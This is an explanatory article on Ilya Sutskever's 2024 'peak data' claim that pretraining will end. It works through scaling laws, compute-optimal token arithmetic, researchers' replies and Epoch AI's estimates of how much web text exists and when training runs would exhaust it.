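# The "Peak Data" Claim and the Forecast That Pretraining Would End

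## How language models learn from text, and why bigger models need more of it

"Peak data" is the claim that developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have already gathered most of the human-written text they can train on, so the supply no longer grows along with the models. Ilya Sutskever popularized the phrase in December 2024, when he said at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, that pretraining, the kind of training that uses this text, would end. Sutskever co-wrote the 2014 sequence-to-sequence paper, which was early in showing that neural networks could translate whole sentences. He also co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, the year he founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

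His argument depends on a numerical relation between the computation developers use to train a model and the amount of text it needs. The relation can be derived in a few lines of algebra from two papers, published in 2020 and 2022.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, such as a short word, a piece of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) give an average of about 0.8 English words per token.

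To train a model on the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", a program gives it "The" and reads off the probability of "cat", then gives it "The cat" and reads off the probability of "sat", and so on to the end. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" the model assigns 10% to "mat" and spreads the rest over "floor", "sofa" and thousands of less likely tokens. The program computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "mat". The loss is 2.3 at 10% and would have been 0.7 at 50%. The program then shifts the model's parameters slightly to make "mat" more likely in that place.

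Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Developers can therefore train on almost any writing, in whatever quantity they can collect. Predicting well across a large and mixed body of text takes a good deal of knowledge, such as grammar for the sentence about the cat and chemistry for a chemistry textbook. The loss cannot fall to zero, though, since even a perfect reader of English could not be sure whether the cat sat on the mat or the sofa.

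Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model does this exercise over a very large body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of models from Meta. Meta pretrained the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. About half of the mix was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and the rest was code and text in many languages.

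A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. All training after pretraining is called post-training. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on example instructions with answers, and then on human preferences between answers. Many developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a score for the result. When the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed and the computation goes into producing answers, which is called inference. Peak data is a claim about pretraining because that stage uses the trillions of tokens of human text.

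### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, introduced the version that shaped the field. Its largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters and its largest dataset had 23 billion tokens, which is small by later standards. Across that range, the loss fell along a smooth curve as the parameters, the data or the compute grew, as long as the other two were not limiting.

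Loss falls slowly as training compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with model size and data well chosen, the loss is proportional to 1/C^0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. No theorem establishes this relationship, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes such laws as local empirical models whose slopes differ from one regime to another.

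Kaplan and colleagues also found that most of any increase in training compute should go toward a larger model rather than more data. Optimal model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and dataset size only as C^0.27, so ten times the compute meant a model about 5.4 times as large and a dataset only 1.9 times as large. Developers followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

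Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the division. They trained more than 400 models, of up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the lower limit on loss for any model. The term A / N^α is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, so the first term shrinks as the second grows. Compute-optimal training uses the split between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss.

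Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find that the best number of parameters (N) and the best number of training tokens (D) each grow roughly as the square root of compute. A model with twice as many parameters should therefore be trained on twice as much text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced part of the disagreement with the 2020 paper to its use of the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model.

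Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at full scale. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, a model four times as large trained on less than a quarter as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is a strong result, although, as they pointed out, it compares only two large runs.

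These formulas appealed to companies with money to spend because they made results predictable. A developer can train a set of small models cheaply, fit the curve to their results, and estimate how a much larger one will perform. Meta did this for Llama 3. Its trial runs used at most 10^22 FLOP, and the final run used 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four thousand times more. From the trials, Meta's researchers extrapolated that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, and they built something very close to that. Their forecast of benchmark scores, which needed a further step from loss to accuracy, was only slightly too low.

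In a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever described the commercial case for scaling. He said research may yield nothing, whereas a company that adds data and compute to a known recipe knows it will get something. He called scaling "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". The low risk depends on all the ingredients, including text, growing together.

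### The compute-optimal rule

The amount of text follows from two numbers. The first is the cost of reading a token. Kaplan and colleagues count about 2 FLOP per parameter to run a token through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about twice as much again to work out the adjustments, which makes 6 in all. Total training compute is therefore

C = 6 × N × D

For Chinchilla this gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 5.76 × 10^23 that Hoffmann and colleagues report for the Gopher budget. The other number is their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so that N = D/20. Substituting gives C = (6/20) × D^2, and hence

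D = √((20/6) × C)

Villalobos and colleagues use this equation to project the demand for text. They start with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the training compute that outsiders estimated for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the leading models of 2023. Multiplying by 20/6 gives 1.67 × 10^26, whose square root is about 1.3 × 10^13, or 13 trillion tokens. The table extends this calculation by two more steps.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal text (tokens) | Compute-optimal size (parameters) |
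|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 13 trillion | 0.65 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| 5 × 10^27 | 129 trillion | 6.5 trillion |

Under the 2022 recipe, a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text, because the extra compute is split between training a larger model and training it on more text. The same increase in compute called for only about 3.5 times the text under the 2020 recipe. A limit on the supply of text would have seemed remote to a developer who followed Kaplan and colleagues, but after 2022 developers had reason to calculate when they would reach it.

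The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the constants listed in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024), gives a rough estimate of what happens if compute keeps growing but text does not. If compute grows 100-fold from the first row of the table, and model and text both grow tenfold, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about half. If the text stays at 13 trillion tokens and the model grows 100-fold instead, that part falls by only about a quarter. Further growth of the model yields less and less, because the B / D^β term stays the same. These figures extrapolate far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, so their precise values deserve little trust. The direction is less doubtful, since Kaplan and colleagues also saw diminishing returns whenever they held either model size or data fixed.

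The estimate of about 20 tokens per parameter holds up when the models' parameters are counted differently, but there is evidence that the best ratio varies between datasets. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, refitted the law under three interpretations of them, and got about 20 each time. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which higher-quality text lowered the best ratio, while Meta's own fit for Llama 3 implies about 41 tokens per parameter. At a given computing budget, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of the ratio, so doubling the ratio requires only about 40% more text.

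Another assumption matters more for the peak-data argument. D in the formula is the number of tokens the model reads in training, which equals the size of the dataset only if the model makes one full pass, reading everything once. Hoffmann and colleagues stopped all their runs before the end of the first pass, so their experiments did not measure how much a model gains from reading the same text again.

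### Training on more text than the rule gives

The compute-optimal rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training computation and ignores the computation needed to run the model afterwards. Sardana and colleagues count about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token a model processes in use. A smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one in quality and take less computation to run. The extra training reduces total computation if the model is used enough, and Sardana and colleagues estimate that developers should take this into account from around a billion requests. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Training a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text instead cuts the total computation for training and use by 28%.

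This only works if small models keep improving well past the compute-optimal point. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at the highest ratios they tried, which were 10,000 for the smallest model and at most 1,000 for the others. It fell more slowly than a formula fitted at ordinary ratios would predict, so the extra text helps less than the 2022 law suggests.

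Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than is compute-optimal. It trained the 8-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Training a model on more text than the compute-optimal rule calls for uses up text sooner. Villalobos and colleagues consider 100 tokens per parameter, five times the usual ratio, a reasonable guess at what developers will choose. With the same compute, a model then trains on √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which at 5 × 10^25 FLOP means 29 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion. In their projection, a single training run would use all the suitable public text about a year earlier as a result. They still use the compute-optimal rule as their main case because the largest models, for which extra training costs the most, usually stay closer to it than small ones do.

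## What Sutskever claimed in December 2024

Sutskever made the claim in Vancouver on Friday 13 December 2024, in a talk accepting a NeurIPS Test of Time award, which goes to papers from the conference of ten years earlier. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) named two winners instead of the usual one. One was the sequence-to-sequence paper, which Sutskever wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, and which other researchers had by then cited more than 27,000 times. His talk was titled "Sequence to sequence learning with neural networks: what a decade". Thousands of people attended, according to the Reuters report *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024). A Chinese blog post, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, reproduces the captions from the video of the talk slide by slide, with a few transcription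 errors.

### The 2014 recipe and the "age of pre-training"

Sutskever began with slides he had shown in 2014. He summarized the paper as an autoregressive model (one that predicts the next token), a large neural network and a large dataset. He and his co-authors had bet that if a model predicted the next token well enough, it would capture the right distribution over whole sequences and could therefore translate a sentence.

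They also had a reason to expect large networks to work. Biological neurons are slow, so a person who does something in a fraction of a second can only be using a short chain of neural steps. If artificial neurons are similar enough to biological ones, a ten-layer network could carry out the same steps. They chose ten layers because that was the depth they knew how to train. Sutskever conceded that other parts of the work had not held up. He now thought it unwise to have given each layer its own processor, a method the team had reported made the work 3.5 times faster with eight processors.

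The old talk had concluded that training a very big neural network on a very big dataset guarantees success. Sutskever said this was arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis, the view that models improve reliably as developers enlarge them and their training data. He said it led to the "age of pre-training", with GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws. He credited three former colleagues with making it work: Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models; Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper; and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He said very large networks trained on huge datasets had driven all the progress visible in 2024.

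Sutskever mentioned in passing one weakness of the best available learning algorithms, which is that they need as many data points as the network has parameters, while people do better. This ratio is looser than the one Hoffmann and colleagues measured, but under both, the need for text grows in proportion to the model's size. It is the only reason he gave in the talk for thinking that pretraining needs ever more data.

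### The slide on compute and data

The next slide was titled "Pre-training as we know it will end". *OpenAI Cofounder Says 'Peak Data' Reached* (Low, 2024), a repost of a report in The Verge, gives its wording. Under "Compute is growing", Sutskever listed better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters. Under "Data is not growing", he wrote that "we have but one internet" and called it "the fossil fuel of AI".

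Sutskever said the phrase "peak data" aloud, but it was not on the slide. After explaining that data was "created somehow and now we use it", he said "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". A second transcription, CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, has "hit" instead of "achieved", but either verb describes something that had already happened.

Sutskever said that pretraining "as we know it" would "unquestionably" end, which leaves room for pretraining in some other form. He added that the data already in hand would "still let us go quite far", and he hedged the fossil-fuel comparison by introducing it as something "you can even go as far as to say". He gave no date for the end of pretraining. People who quote the talk sometimes apply his phrase "I'm not saying when" to that prediction, but he said it several minutes later, about the abilities of future superintelligent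 systems.

### What might come after

Sutskever then listed three possible successors to pretraining, which he presented as other people's speculations. The first was agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. He did not define the term but was sure that "eventually something will happen" with them. The second was synthetic data, which is training data that a model writes or rewrites. He called working out what that means in practice "a big challenge". The third was inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while it answers. His example was o1, a model OpenAI had released in preview that September, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it replies. He said all three were good things to try and did not rank them.

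None of the three needs more human-written text on the scale that pretraining does, though each still starts from a model pretrained on such text.

He followed the list with a graph from biology. It plots the brain mass of mammals against their body mass, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. On such axes a power law,

brain mass = k × (body mass)^b

becomes a straight line whose slope is the exponent b. For illustration, if b is 0.75, an animal ten times as heavy as another has a brain about 5.6 times as heavy, and if b is 1.5 the brain is about 32 times as heavy. Most mammals lie close to one line, and Sutskever said that the nonhuman primates on the graph follow basically the same one. Hominids, the group he described as close relatives of humans such as Neanderthals and *Homo habilis*, lie on a line with a different slope. He gave no figure for either.

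He took the graph as a precedent for a new kind of scaling. He said the field had so far scaled only "the first thing that we figured out how to scale", and that researchers would without doubt find another. The graph supports the point that a scaling exponent can change when the underlying system changes, but it doesn't indicate what AI researchers would scale next. The analogy is also loose, because the graph relates two measurements of the same animals, while a scaling law relates the resources used in training to the resulting error.

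Sutskever ended the talk by discussing the longer term. He found it hard to reconcile the high test scores of current models with how easily they become confused. He expected later systems to be agents in a real sense and to reason, which would make them harder to predict, much as the best chess programs are unpredictable to the best human players. He also expected them to "understand things from limited data". That prediction matters for the argument about pretraining because a system that learns well from little data does not need a growing internet.

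### The argument in numbered steps

Put in order, the reasoning behind the slide is this:

1. The compute available for training keeps growing.
2. The human-written text available for training does not, because there is only one internet.
3. Pretraining keeps producing gains only if compute and text grow together.
4. So pretraining, as developers have practised it, will end.

Sutskever stated steps 1, 2 and 4. He left step 3 to his audience, most of whom knew the scaling laws.

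Step 1 was the least controversial. Sutskever counted better algorithms as a source of compute, which is fair for an algorithm that reaches the same loss with fewer operations. But the slide left out a different kind of improvement, an algorithm that learns more from each token and so makes the existing text go further.

Step 2 is false if read literally, since people add text to the internet every day. What matters is how fast the text grows compared with what training runs require. Under the compute-optimal rule, a run with four times the compute needs twice the text. Let S be the data stock, meaning here the usable public text that people have written, and D the text that the largest run reads today, in a single pass. Suppose compute grows by a factor g each year and the stock by a factor s. After t years the run needs D × g^(t/2) tokens and the stock holds S × s^t. Setting the two equal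 gives the time until the text runs short:

t = ln(S/D) / (½ ln g − ln s)

If the stock of data is ten times what the largest training run uses and compute quadruples every year, the shortage arrives in about 3.3 years with a fixed stock, or about 3.9 years if the stock grows by 10% a year. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that modest growth of the internet delays the shortage without preventing it. To prevent it, the stock would have to double every year, as the data used by the largest run does.

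The argument depends most on step 3. The strong version, that pretraining stops improving models once the supply of text stops growing, does not follow from the scaling laws, which still predict a shrinking gain from training a larger model on the same text. A weaker version, that adding compute without new text improves models much less, is well supported for models trained on each text once. Even the weaker version assumes that developers will keep training models on text the way they do now, an assumption that several of Sutskever's critics later attacked.

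This uncertainty carries over to the conclusion. "As we know it" could refer to the whole practice of enlarging pretraining runs, or only to training each new model on more new web text. If developers changed how they used web text but kept enlarging pretraining runs, Sutskever and his critics could both claim to have been right.

### Three readings of the claim

For that reason it helps to split the claim into three readings, which Sutskever ran together in about half a minute of speech:

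- **(a)** The supply of human web text is finite and will stop growing relative to compute.
- **(b)** Developers had already reached that limit in 2024.
- **(c)** Pretraining would stop being a main source of progress.

"Data is not growing" is claim (a), "we've achieved peak data" is claim (b), and "pre-training will end" is claim (c), and each needs its own evidence.

| Reading | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
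|---|---|---|
| (a) Text stops growing relative to compute | Measurements in which usable text grows more slowly than the needs of the largest training runs | Usable text that keeps pace with those needs, or an end to the growth of compute |
| (b) Developers reached the limit in 2024 | Runs in 2024 that read nearly all usable text, and later models with no more distinct human text | Training sets in 2024 that were a small part of the usable text, or that grew a good deal afterwards |
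| (c) Pretraining stops being a main source of progress | Larger pretraining runs that add little when post-training stays the same | Larger or better pretraining runs that still bring big gains |

Reading (a) is the easiest to accept. Its first half is nearly trivial, since any stock of text is finite. Its second half makes a substantive claim, but a weaker one than it seems. Text could fall behind compute for years and still be sufficient, because what matters for pretraining is how s compares with the square root of g in the formula above.

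Reading (b) means that S/D was already close to 1. It is the boldest of the three and the hardest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the size of their training sets. Whether it is true also depends on what counts as usable data. A developer might have used up the good mathematics on the web and still have trillions of tokens of ordinary prose left.

Reading (c) can be true for reasons unrelated to data. Developers might move effort away from pretraining because larger clusters take too long to build, or because reinforcement learning gives more improvement for the same money. In either case, Sutskever's forecast would come true even though his argument for it was wrong. The forecast could also fail even if text ran short as he said, because researchers might find other ways to keep pretraining productive. A clean test of (c) would vary the pretraining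 run and hold post-training constant, which only the large laboratories can afford to do at full scale.

### What he had said in 2023

Sutskever had publicly discussed the same limit in 2023, when he was still chief scientist of OpenAI. Patel asked him in an interview whether the company was running out of "reasoning tokens" on the internet. Sutskever replied that some people claimed developers would eventually run out of tokens of every kind. "I think this will happen one day", he said, and by then "we need to have other ways of training models" that improve them "without more data". When Patel asked whether more data was still available, Sutskever answered, "I would say the data situation is still quite good", adding, "There's still lots to go. But at some point the data will run out."

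In 2023, then, he already held reading (a) and denied (b) for the time being. He stated (c) as a conditional, saying that other methods would have to take over once the text ran out. By December 2024 he was describing the limit on text as already reached. He did not say in the talk what had persuaded him, or estimate how much text existed or how much of it the laboratories had used.

Sutskever had already discussed ideas from his list of successors to pretraining in the older interview. He told Patel that AI systems produced most of the data used in reinforcement learning, while people supplied the judgments that train the scoring model, and he hoped human teachers would do 1% of the work. He said that models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they had to answer straight away but quite good when "they are allowed to think out loud". Inference-time compute relies on the same observation.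 He also thought that text alone could still take models very far, and that the most valuable tokens were those "speaking about smarter things".

In April 2023 he named a different obstacle. In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he said the leap from GPT-1 to GPT-3 had been quick because companies already owned data centers that they were not using for single training runs, and someone only had to decide to reallocate them. Once the runs filled those data centers, progress from scaling would slow because companies had to build new ones before the next step up. Asked about a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the limits of scaling, he guessed that Altman had meant something like "the age of easy scaling has ended". Larger networks would still be better, but they would take a great deal of effort and cost a lot.

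That account treated compute as the limit on progress, while Sutskever's 2024 talk described it as still growing. Both can be true, since compute can grow more slowly than it did in the GPT-3 years and still outpace the supply of text. But they explain any slowdown differently, and disappointing models in 2024 could not by themselves have shown which explanation was right.

In another conversation from the same month, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever said that networks learn slowly and that developers compensate by training them on huge amounts of data. A student can learn calculus from two textbooks and perhaps 200 exercises, whereas a network needs a very large number of mathematics books. He added that faster learning begins to emerge as the networks improve. On this view, networks need so much text because of present methods, and a better method might need less. Step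 3 of the argument then holds only as long as those methods remain in use.

### How researchers replied

Many of the replies in late 2024 addressed a wider dispute that had begun before the talk. A month earlier, Sutskever had told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and news reports had described disappointing new models at several laboratories.

His co-author Vinyals, by then a leader of Google's Gemini models, came close to accepting reading (c), but for reasons other than data. The Decoder reported his view that making models bigger was no longer enough, because each improvement now takes exponentially more effort and resources. Kaplan and colleagues' law had implied such diminishing returns from the start. They would have appeared even with unlimited text, so they are poor evidence for a data limit. In late 2025, the Gemini team argued that pretraining was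 still valuable.

In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay that circulated within a week of the talk, Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of AI, questioned Sutskever's motives more than his premise. They noted that prominent insiders had abruptly changed their position on scaling, and they called the data shortage an old and endlessly repeated point. They suggested that Sutskever might be stressing it now because his new company had to convince investors that it could compete with far richer rivals. Such a motive would be a reason to give his opinion less weight, but it has no bearing on how much text there is.

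Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, summarized the essay and the evidence then circulating for (c), which was that no large laboratory had produced a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. This is equally consistent with a shortage of text and with Sutskever's 2023 explanation, since building a much larger data center takes about two years.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, the institute behind the projections of Villalobos and colleagues, partly accepted the data premise. Shortly before the talk, he told TIME that high-quality data was scarce, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. He did not think that scaling would stop, but said it might not be enough by itself because every tenfold increase in scale had required new innovations. Amodei was more dismissive, remarking that "at every stage of scaling, there are always arguments" against it. His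 track record gives the remark some weight, but the failure of past objections is weak evidence against the next one, and he too was raising money for a laboratory.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, was willing to grant a plateau in pretraining, but argued that it would be a mistake to read this as a hard ceiling on AI progress because AI development involves more than pretraining. Sutskever would have agreed, since he spent the second half of his talk on what would come next.

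The most direct challenge came from two Google researchers, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Patel interviewed them about a week after NeurIPS and published the interview in February 2025. Dean said that people were claiming the field was almost out of textual data, and added, "I don't really believe that". He objected to step 3, because he thought that far more capable models could be trained on the text that already exists, and did not claim that there was more text to find.

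One way, Dean suggested, would be to make something like a hundred passes over the world's text with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing. Researchers had invented dropout for images and mostly did not use it for text. Dean admitted that the method would take a lot of compute. At a fixed model size, a hundred passes take a hundred times the compute of one. But if Sutskever is right that compute keeps growing while text does not, this is one way to use the extra compute. Dean offered the idea as a conjecture, without experimental results.

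He also thought that the training objective was wasteful because it treats every token the same. A model might do more work on the words that follow "the answer is" than on "the". Shazeer wanted models to learn from a text forwards and backwards, and pointed out that a person has seen only about a billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15,000 times as many. He added that learning in some fields requires hardly any outside data. A chess program, for example, can improve by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Dean said that laboratories had barely begun to use another large source, visual data. He also thought that models should take actions during training and observe the results, as infants do when they drop things.

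Patel replied that the gap between people and models could support either conclusion. Language models might have orders of magnitude of efficiency still to gain, or they might be doing something quite different from what people do, in which case human efficiency would not show that models can match it. Dean answered that predicting the next token is only partly like human learning. Someone who reads a chapter of a textbook may then try the questions at the back, he said, and "that's a different kind of thing".

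## How much text there is to train on

Readings (a) and (b) both depend on how much text there is and how fast developers are using it. The fullest public attempt to estimate both is a paper by Villalobos and colleagues, published in 2022 and largely rewritten in 2024. The two versions give dates for the shortage that differ by about four years, mostly because the researchers changed their minds about which text is usable.

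### Counting the tokens on the web

In 2024 they started from the indexed web, the pages that a search engine has recorded and can return as results. Three quantities give the amount of text on it:

tokens = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Villalobos and colleagues inferred the number of pages in Google's index from how common certain words are. Suppose a word appears on 1% of the pages in a large sample of the web. If Google reports 2.5 billion results for that word, its index must hold about 250 billion pages. They did this with 100 words, from common to rare. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

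At about 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, 250 billion pages contain about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each quantity, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

They made similar estimates for Common Crawl and the whole web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, has about 75 billion distinct addresses, which gives 130 trillion tokens. The whole web, including the social media posts that search engines cannot reach, has roughly 3,100 trillion.

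The estimate for the indexed web could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It may be too high because the researchers used Google's API, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. It could instead be too low, because about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, while one survey puts the English share of the web at only 20%. If the survey is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times as large as they estimated.

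Much of this text is not worth training on. The researchers assume that 10% to 40% survives filtering for quality and duplicates. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) reports that the makers of FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered web text, threw away about 85% of the tokens they started with. The quality cutoff is a judgment, and a developer who needs more text can lower it a little.

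Developers can also train on good text more than once, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as multiplying the stock by 2 to 5. Experiments on repeated passes test how much this helps. After adjusting for both filtering and repetition, they estimate the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Rough midpoints give a similar figure, since a fifth of the raw 510 trillion tokens, read three times, is 306 trillion. The two adjustments partly cancel, so the effective stock is not far below the raw one.

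### When one run would read all of it

In spring 2024, the largest training set of known size was Meta's for Llama 3, at 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues found that the training sets of notable models were growing about 2.4-fold a year. Their forecast averages two projections. One continues that historical trend, and the other uses the compute-optimal rule to estimate dataset size from expected training compute. The two stay close until around 2030, when limits on money, chips and electricity begin to slow growth in the compute-based projection.

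The supply hardly grows by comparison. The size of Google's index has wandered around a stable average for a decade, which surprised the researchers, since the number of internet users rises by about 1.8% a year. They offer three possible explanations:

- Old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive. Most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year.
- Google may be holding its index to a fixed size.
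- Their methods may miss growth outside Western countries.

The 2022 version estimated that the total stock of text grew by about 7% a year, and its highest figure for any single source was about 17%, for Common Crawl. Demand grows 2.4-fold a year, an increase of 140%. On these figures, reading (a) is right as long as training sets keep growing at that rate, and no plausible error in the estimated growth of the web would change that.

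With a nearly fixed stock S and a largest training set D that grows 2.4-fold a year, the earlier formula for the time left reduces to

t = ln(S/D) / ln 2.4

Each doubling of the stock delays the shortage by only about nine and a half months, and a tenfold increase delays it by 2.6 years. Training sets would take 3.4 years to grow from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, reaching that size in the autumn of 2027. The full forecast by Villalobos and colleagues is similar. Their median year for exhaustion is 2028, when a single run would use about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and their 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. They count the effective stock as exhausted when one training run uses all of it. The next run could use the same text again but would have no new text to add.

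The date depends heavily on which stock of text is counted. The table applies the formula above and the compute-optimal rule to three stocks, starting from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024.

| Stock of text | Tokens (trillions) | Compute-optimal run that uses it up (FLOP) | Date at 2.4-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable part of Common Crawl, one pass | 13–52 | 5 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^26 | Before April 2024 to autumn 2025 |
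| Usable part of the indexed web, one pass | 51–204 | 8 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^28 | Autumn 2025 to spring 2027 |
| Effective stock of the indexed web, with repeated passes | 100–1,000 | 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 | Mid-2026 to early 2029 |

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025, shows how far apart the answers are. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If xAI had spent all of that on one compute-optimal pass, the model would have read about 39 trillion tokens. That is three quarters of the most generous estimate of what is usable in Common Crawl, and three times the least generous one. But a run that used up the effective stock of the indexed web would need about 100 times as much compute. Both statements describe the same model at the same moment. (The 39 trillion is a calculation, and xAI may have divided its compute quite differently.)

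Reading (b), that developers had reached the limit by December 2024, therefore holds only for a narrow stock. A developer that relied on Common Crawl, filtered it as strictly as FineWeb, and trained on each page once had about 20 trillion tokens, not much more than Meta had already used, and would have felt close to a peak. A developer with a crawl as wide as Google's index had between three and fourteen times Meta's total for a single pass, and about twenty times with repetition. Sutskever may have been describing the practical limit that people at the laboratories were running into, but on the wider measures he was early by two years or more.

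The date when the text runs out also depends on commercial choices. To estimate how far developers will exceed the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, Villalobos and colleagues modeled a profit-maximizing developer that divides a fixed budget of compute between training a model and selling its output. Customers buy more when the model is better and less when the price is higher. If customers care only moderately about price, the developer does best close to the compute-optimal ratio. If they are more sensitive to price, the best choice is about five times that ratio, and if they also respond strongly to quality, it can reach a hundred times. In their summary of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the text runs out in 2027 at five times the usual ratio and in 2025 at a hundred times. Few people know how customers will respond to prices several years ahead,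 and better counts of web pages cannot remove that uncertainty.

Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Villalobos and colleagues used the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate what would happen if the text stayed at 300 trillion tokens and only the model grew. The model would improve by as much as it would from a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited text, but this would take between a hundred and a thousand times the compute. They estimate that progress would continue this way for another three to six years, slowing until it levelled off. They call this a toy model, and the earlier caution about extrapolating the formula applies here too.

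### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 version had treated good and bad text as separate stocks. The researchers counted text as good if it had passed some filter, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors, or votes on the discussion site Reddit. They looked at three training sets of the time and found that about half of each was selected web writing, 15% to 20% was books, and 10% to 20% was scientific papers. They then estimated the total text in digitized books, scientific papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of an ideal training set, and scaled up to get an estimate of 9 trillion words of good text, or about 11 trillion tokens.

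Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) summarized that first version in *Will we run out of ML data?*, giving median dates for exhausting this stock of early 2024 on one projection and mid-2024 on the other. The paper's abstract gave the date as "likely before 2026". The team expected text of any quality to run out between 2030 and 2050. They estimated that larger stock at about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, depending on who was collecting it. A single rich company such as Google could probably collect 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together could collect ten times that. Collecting ten times more again would require a worldwide effort to record phone calls, messages and meetings, which they considered far beyond what the public would accept.

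In one sense the 2022 forecast came true on schedule. By the spring of 2024 Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence. This caused no shortage, because the forecast had put the line between good and bad text in the wrong place. "chinchilla's wild implications", an earlier 2022 blog post that Villalobos and colleagues cite as background, was further off. It concluded that there was only enough data for a model about 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Under the compute-optimal rule that means roughly 2.2 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 used about seven times as many.

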